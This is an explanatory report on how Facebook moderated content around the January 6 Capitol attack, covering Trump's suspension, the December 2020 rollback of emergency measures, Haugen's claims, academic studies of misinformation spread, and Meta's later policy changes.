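Rioters entered the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Eastern time on January 6. Later that afternoon Trump posted a video in which he told them to "go home now" but also said "We love you" and repeated his claim that the election was stolen. Facebook took the video down. Iowa Public Radio's *Trump Video No Longer On Twitter, Facebook, YouTube* quotes Rosen's explanation on Twitter that the video "on balance" made further violence more likely. Rosen called the situation an emergency.

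YouTube removed the same video under its December rule against claims of widespread election fraud. Facebook had no such rule, so Rosen had to defend a judgment about the video's likely effect. The video also told people to leave, so removing it carried a risk too. Rosen acknowledged this with the words "on balance", but his tweet did not explain how Facebook had weighed the risk of removing the video against the risk of leaving it up.

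That day Rosen and Bickert (2021), in *Our Response to the Violence in Washington*, listed what else Facebook was removing: praise for the storming of the Capitol, calls to bring weapons anywhere in the US, calls for protests that would break Washington's curfew, and attempts to repeat the violence. Facebook now also treated protesters' own photos and videos from the Capitol as promoting a crime. It brought back several of the emergency measures it had withdrawn in December, and required more group administrators to approve posts before they appeared.

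That evening, Facebook recorded two policy violations against Trump's Page and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. Some employees thought this was too weak. "Do you genuinely think 24 hours is a meaningful ban?" one asked on the internal message board, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. Another wrote that Facebook had been "fueling this fire for a long time" (Riley, 2021, *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*). By the next morning, the company had made the block indefinite, with a minimum of two weeks.

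On January 21 Facebook referred the suspension to the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its content decisions. According to Meta's *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook*, the board upheld the suspension on May 5 but called its open-ended length an "indeterminate and standardless penalty". Facebook then set the term at two years. In January 2023 its parent company announced it would restore Trump's accounts, as Fresh Air's *Social media's role in Jan. 6 was left out* (2023) noted.

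### How much the removals prevented

The removals that Rosen and Bickert described came too late to prevent most of the engagement with the posts. NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Too little, too late* (2023) examined more than two million Facebook posts from around the time of the riot and identified 10,811 removed posts from 2,551 US news sources. The researchers estimated how many likes, comments and other interactions each removed post would have drawn if it had stayed up, and compared that with the number it drew before removal.

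Removal prevented only 21 percent of the predicted engagement, as posts had typically drawn most of their interactions by the time they came down. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts. This prevented less than one percent, because almost everyone who was going to react already had.

These are estimates for news sources, so they do not measure how quickly Facebook removed posts in private Stop the Steal groups. Engagement is also a rough measure of harm. But the basic problem applies to any post that spreads quickly, because most of the audience sees it early and it can't be removed until a person or system identifies it. Automatic demotion can start sooner, which is a good reason to have it running before an emergency.

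### Restrictions before the inauguration

On January 11 Rosen and Bickert announced that Facebook would remove content containing the phrase "stop the steal" under its policy on coordinating harm. They explained that people were still organizing potentially violent events against the result, and that some of those involved in the attack had used the phrase. Facebook would continue to allow "robust conversations" about the outcome, so a user could still make the same false claim in other words.

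Four days later they added a block on new events near the White House, the Capitol and state capitol buildings. Facebook would also stop some US users from creating live videos, events, groups or Pages, based on "signals such as repeat violations of our policies".

The committee staff draft describes what was probably the same restriction. Facebook stopped 8,500 accounts, which it called a "bad risky actor cohort", from creating groups, events or livestreams and from running Pages. About 700 belonged to administrators and the most active commenters of Pages that Facebook had removed for links to militias or conspiracy networks. The other 7,800 all followed one particular Page, whose name Facebook redacted. If this was the measure that Rosen and Bickert announced, their public example of repeat violations poorly described how Facebook had chosen more than 90 percent of the accounts.

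Facebook also acted faster against the Patriot Party, a movement that recruited from Stop the Steal. After removing its groups, the company restricted other groups that many of their members joined. According to the leaked study, these lessons explain much of the movement's failure to grow as large as Stop the Steal. But the study also found that less committed Stop the Steal supporters never took up the new name, so the Patriot Party may have been less popular to begin with.

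### Sandberg's claim about where the attack was organized

Reuters interviewed Sheryl Sandberg at a conference on January 11. Asked whether Facebook could have acted sooner, she said that most of the organizing had happened on other platforms and that these lacked Facebook's "abilities to stop hate", its standards and its transparency (Snopes, *Did Sheryl Sandberg Suggest US Capitol Riot Was Not Organized on Facebook?*, 2021). She also said that enforcement was "never perfect" and that there were surely still things on Facebook (The Hill, *Facebook’s Sandberg claims Capitol riots organized mostly on other social media platforms*).

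Forbes later found that Facebook was by far the most cited social media site in the charging documents against alleged rioters. This is weaker evidence against Sandberg than it looks, because Facebook had far more users than the fringe platforms, and a charging document could cite Facebook because a defendant had posted a photo there from inside the Capitol, even if the defendant had planned nothing on the site.

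Sandberg had a point about tactical planning. Users of TheDonald.win, a pro-Trump forum, discussed building gallows and shared maps of the Capitol's tunnels. Fishman's team found that the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, two far-right organizations, had difficulty coordinating on Facebook. But Facebook mattered a great deal in leading people to believe that the election was stolen and to decide to travel to Washington. The Kremers' organization, Women for America First, obtained the permit for the January 6 rally and used Facebook's removal of the first group as a rallying cry on its bus tour beforehand. The committee's staff examined the Facebook activity of more than 300 defendants and found them in over 1,700 groups, where they mostly read political disinformation that other people had posted.

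The leaked study said that movements that grew on Facebook "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection", and it faulted the company for failing to recognize and contain them. That is a serious admission, but the study did not say that Facebook itself had incited the attack. Some coverage went further than the study. Michigan Public's story, which NPR produced, applied the quoted words to Facebook itself and stated that the company had acknowledged this.

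## Were the measures lifted too early?

In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, accused the company of switching off its protections "as soon as the election was over" in order "to prioritize growth over safety". She said this in a *60 Minutes* interview, which CBS News' *Whistleblower* reproduces. At a Senate hearing two days later, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether Facebook had done this because the safeguards reduced profits. Raw Story's *Whistleblower* (2021) reports that Haugen replied that the company "wanted that growth back".

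Her timing was off. Facebook introduced several of the measures after Election Day and began withdrawing them about four weeks later.

News outlets differed on what she claimed. VOA noted that she did not directly link the rollback to the attack on the Capitol, while Fortune (2021) reported that she alleged it had contributed. *Whistleblower to Senate*, a report on the hearing, also attributed that view to her, and quoted Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, calling it "ludicrous". Facebook's replies mostly addressed a much stronger claim, that the rollback caused the attack.

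### Rosen's reply

Rosen answered on October 22, after NPR had reported on the documents Haugen had copied. He described the temporary measures as a small part of a larger strategy. Facebook had used them in response to specific signals, such as spikes in reported content, and had turned some off "responsibly and gradually" as those signals returned to earlier levels. Many others stayed on through Inauguration Day. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame January 6 on how Facebook had handled one item in a long list, saying responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

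The list of measures was long, and some of them lasted. Facebook had banned more than 890 militarized movements by the time Rosen wrote. From late 2019 it had also phased out ranking models that promoted political posts because users were likely to reshare them, and it never brought those models back for the election. But the length of the list doesn't show how much each measure did. Facebook's permanent rules did not cover the claim that the election was stolen, so for most of November it relied on a temporary measure to address that claim, demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords.

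### Which measures stayed on

Rosen's claim that Facebook kept "many" of its emergency measures is fair. The company withdrew at least 34 of the 63, so it may have kept up to 29. It never resumed recommending civic groups or groups less than 21 days old, and it kept demoting political videos from news Pages with low quality scores.

He was less convincing when he wrote that many measures were still in place more than a month after news outlets called the race for Biden on November 7. By December 7, Facebook had ended the keyword demotion, the comment freeze in high-risk groups, the demotion of repeat sharers of misinformation and demotion in proportion to confidence. It had also halved the strength of its restriction on links from unknown sites. Rosen's sentence is true of the measures that remained, but it does not mention that the company had already ended its strongest tool against hate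 speech.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told NPR that "the measures we did need remained in place well into February", as Michigan Public reported. The committee staff draft gives start and end dates for 12 measures. Three of them ended in February or later, but they did not remain in place throughout, because Facebook switched off all three in December before bringing them back. The news-quality demotion, for example, ended on February 16 but was off from December 10 to January 13. Others among the 63 measures may have run without a break.

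### Whether incitement was the right signal

The best evidence for Rosen's side is that Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December. However, the emergency measures were running while the metrics fell and may have caused part of the fall. One way to find out is to weaken a measure slowly and watch what happens. Facebook did this with some measures, but not with proportional demotion.

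Facebook was also bad at detecting the content it was measuring. An internal study from 2021, which Haugen had copied and CBS News quoted, estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech and about 0.6 percent of violence and incitement. User reports, the example Rosen gave, were especially rare in the groups that worried Facebook most. A metric based on random samples of posts would suffer less from this problem, but it is unclear how much Facebook relied on one.

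In an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dani Lever, another Facebook spokesperson, said the company also used information from law enforcement. The committee staff draft found no significant outreach from law enforcement to the platforms before January 6, in contrast to the "war-room" style of communication on Election Day. The lack of significant outreach from the police and the FBI was therefore weak evidence that the danger had passed.

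By December the main risk had moved from the vote to the transfer of power, which had fixed dates. Electors would vote on December 14, Congress would count their votes on January 6, and Biden would take office on January 20. The amount of incitement users post in one week is a poor guide to what they will do on a known date a month later. Rosen wrote that Facebook had planned its strategy to run through Inauguration Day because it thought a contested result highly likely. That plan is hard to reconcile with a December 8 target for withdrawing the temporary measures while the president was still contesting the result.

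There may have been a legal reason for that date. December 8 was the "safe harbor" deadline, and states that resolved disputes over their electors by then could expect Congress to accept the outcome. The staff draft does not connect the date to this deadline.

Nobody at Facebook could have known on December 8 what would happen on January 6. According to the committee staff draft, January 6 was not a major target for protesters until December 19, when Trump tweeted that there would be a big protest in Washington and that it "will be wild". Staff on Twitter's safety policy team saw users' posts escalate immediately. The chat platform Discord shut down a pro-Trump server within hours.

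Facebook could have restored its measures after December 19. It brought many of them back within about a day of rioters entering the Capitol, so the technical work was evidently manageable. The failure to restore them earlier is easier to criticize than the original decision to withdraw them, because by December 19 the president had called people to a specific place on a specific date.

### The review that Facebook left to others

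Rosen was right to hold the rioters responsible for the violence, but Facebook could still have made it more likely. The company told the Associated Press that stricter controls before January 6 would not have helped, but that claim about cause and effect needs evidence.

The Oversight Board had asked for such evidence in May 2021, when it ruled on Trump's suspension. It called for a comprehensive review of how Facebook's design and policies might have contributed to the story of a stolen election and to the tensions behind the attack. Facebook replied in June that independent researchers and elected officials were better placed to review this objectively, and pointed to its existing partnership with outside academics.

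Facebook had passed the question to the outside academics in that partnership, which later produced the largest study of how false posts spread during the election. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the academics asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, for more details about the emergency measures but did not receive them. They needed those details to answer the question, and had to reconstruct the timeline from leaks and journalism instead.

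### What Facebook measured itself

The most impressive internal figure is a drop of roughly 42 percent in views of misinformation in groups. The committee staff draft cites it as evidence that demoting users who repeatedly shared misinformation was especially effective. But according to the company chart behind the figure, misinformation's share of all group views stayed flat, so views of group posts as a whole must have fallen by about the same proportion. The measure may have helped, but the chart doesn't show that it reduced views of misinformation more than views of other posts. The conflicting start dates for the measure further weaken the link between it and the drop.

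Another measure stopped the News Feed from boosting posts from groups that Facebook considered too risky to recommend. It cut views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4 percent, a small but more believable effect.

In February 2021, Facebook assessed its limits on group invitations. Lower limits reduced confirmed invitations by 16 to 29 percent, people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent, and the number of groups active each day by 1 to 2 percent. The lower limits had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes Facebook cared about most. Facebook also gave what it called anecdotal evidence that the limits slowed fast-growing problem groups, citing the hundreds of people they had stopped from inviting more people to the first Stop the Steal group.

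Both findings can be true. Most Facebook groups are harmless, and few users ever send 100 invitations, so a platform-wide average could easily miss an effect on the handful of dangerous groups the limits were designed to target.

Haugen was right about Facebook's motive for lifting the measures on groups. Facebook removed the cap because it slowed the growth of groups. The assessment cannot have been the reason, since Facebook finished it about two months later. In February, weeks after the attack, the Growth team "urgently" asked to end every emergency measure that applied to groups, also because the measures slowed growth. Haugen's claim is less well supported for the measures that Facebook tied to its incitement metrics, although Michigan Public reported that many integrity staff lobbied to keep safeguards longer or make some permanent.

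One measure they wanted to keep was a limit on "deep reshares", posts that reach a user through a chain of people the user may not know. A Facebook data scientist had estimated in 2019 that controls on deep reshares would cut political misinformation in links by 25 percent and in photos by half. Stone defended using the control sparingly, saying it reduced harmless posts as much as harmful ones.

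### What the academic studies found

González-Bailón and colleagues examined about one billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 1, 2020, and February 1, 2021. For privacy reasons, the researchers had detailed data only on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, which drew just over half of all the views. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers had rated it or a matching post false. About 114,000 of the widely shared posts met that test.

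Daily views of these false posts fell from around 50 million in July to almost none just before Election Day. They jumped the day after the vote, fell again in late November and rose in December. The number of widely shared false posts grew about tenfold in early to mid-December, as Facebook lifted its measures.

The researchers divided the months into periods of heavy and light intervention. The table shows the average number of reshares for posts reshared at least 100 times.

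| Period | Emergency measures | False posts | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8 | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| October 9 to December 10 | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| December 11 to 31 | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 1 to 31 | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

In December, after the rollback, the average size of false posts rose by 16 percent while that of political posts fell by more than 13 percent. Both trends reversed again in January. A general change in interest in politics would probably have moved both kinds of post in the same direction, so this pattern supports the researchers' view that Facebook's interventions mattered.

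The data do not prove that Facebook lifted the measures too early, and the researchers say they cannot establish strong causal mechanisms from them. The decline in false posts began in July, long before most of the emergency measures, and the researchers suspect that Facebook made other changes it never disclosed. The surge right after Election Day happened while many measures were in place, so either they were poorly suited to the new rumors or they could not keep up. The January period begins five days before Facebook restored any of the measures. Facebook exempted politicians' own claims from fact-checking, so the count leaves out much of what Trump posted.

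Their finding about who spread the false posts may matter more for the rollback. Ordinary users started 89 percent of them, and about 1 percent of users accounted for most of the resharing. Facebook's standing penalties for repeat offenders applied to Pages and groups but largely not to users. The emergency demotion of repeat sharers did cover users, but it lasted only four weeks. Of all the measures, this demotion has the clearest case for having ended too early. It targeted the main way false posts spread, and in May 2021 Facebook announced a similar regular policy of penalizing individual users who repeatedly shared misinformation.

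In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset on links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than usual from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021. The researchers were mainly criticizing an earlier experiment in *Science*, which found that Facebook's ranked feed showed users 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than a chronological one. That experiment ran from late September to late December, so the emergency measures probably made the ranked feed look better than it normally was.

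The dip in the untrustworthy share complicates the question of the rollback because it lasted through a period of about a month when the news-quality demotion was off. If that measure had caused the whole dip, the share should have recovered during that month. Measures that Facebook kept may have held it down, or readers may have changed their habits. González-Bailón and colleagues also cite earlier research that found minimal effects from the news-quality measure.

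The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about December. Most posts that users write contain no link, so many false personal posts could spread without changing the figures for news outlets. This would also explain why a measure aimed at publishers did little against rumors that people passed to their friends.

None of this shows that seeing more false posts changed what people believed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes an experiment in which researchers paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, while a control group left for one week. Staying away did not change users' belief in claims of electoral fraud. This seriously undermines any simple account in which Facebook persuaded people that the election was stolen. But the experiment largely preceded Stop the Steal, and because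 it tested the effect on individuals, it could not test whether Facebook helped people who already believed the claim find each other and organize.

### The objection that Facebook suppressed too much

Critics have also attacked Facebook for doing too little or too much before the vote. Avaaz, a campaign group, estimated that earlier action could have prevented 10.1 billion views of Pages that repeatedly shared misinformation. That total includes views of everything those Pages posted, true or false, and people who think Facebook did too much worry about that kind of breadth.

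Their main example is from October 14, 2020, when the *New York Post* reported on emails from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. The FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian operation involving the Biden family. Facebook sent the story to fact-checkers and demoted it while it waited for an answer. National Review reported that employees first thought the story matched the warning exactly, then realized they had no evidence of a hack and limited its spread under the misinformation policy instead.

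Zuckerberg (2024) told the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024 that the story was not Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story". Facebook no longer demotes posts in the US while it waits for fact-checkers (Zuckerberg, 2024; Fortune, 2024). In 2021 Rosen had listed this practice among the company's protections.

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority went further in *Election Interference* (2024), an interim staff report published six days before the 2024 election. It opens with an internal Facebook message from July 2020 in which an employee imagined having to testify about "why we influenced the 2020 elections". *Facebook execs suppressed Hunter Biden laptop scandal* (2024), a *New York Post* article on the committee's website, adds that executives discussed shaping their decisions to please a future Biden administration. The *Post*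 was reporting on its own grievance, but the committee had Facebook's internal messages, and Zuckerberg's admission makes the basic complaint hard to dismiss.

Haugen had told the senators that free speech was a "false choice" here because the safeguards concerned how fast posts spread. That is true of the limits on invitations and deep reshares, but not of the decision to hold back the laptop story or of proportional demotion, which depended on a classifier's estimate of what a post meant.

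The case does show the harm in demoting first and checking later. Facebook wrongly limited a newspaper's story about a candidate's family less than three weeks before an election, and no later correction could make up for the time voters lost. This is a good argument for caution before a vote, but a weaker one for ending the measures nationwide in early December, after the presidential vote. Mistakes would still have done harm then, because Georgia had yet to vote in its Senate runoffs and users with honest doubts about the presidential result would have reached fewer people.

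### Meta's later changes

In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension. That month it also announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, which it began replacing in April with notes written by users. The demotion of repeat sharers relied on fact-checkers' ratings, so Meta could no longer rebuild that measure in its 2020 form if a future American election led to an emergency.

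The change also removed a problem that Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global policy, had raised on November 18, 2020, when colleagues were discussing whether fact-checkers could rate Trump's posts once he left office. According to the committee staff draft, Kaplan warned against a hasty public promise because Trump would almost immediately count as a repeat offender and lose much of his reach while still effectively leading the Republican Party. Kaplan was still Meta's policy chief in October 2026, when Allen (2026) reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* that he would stay through the midterm elections and leave in 2027.

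Rosen, who had become Meta's first chief information security officer, announced in mid-2026 that he was leaving the company. That December, after leaving, he joined the board of Hello Heart, a company that uses AI to help people manage their heart health, according to the Israeli news report *אחרי 13 שנה* ("After 13 years", mako, 2026).
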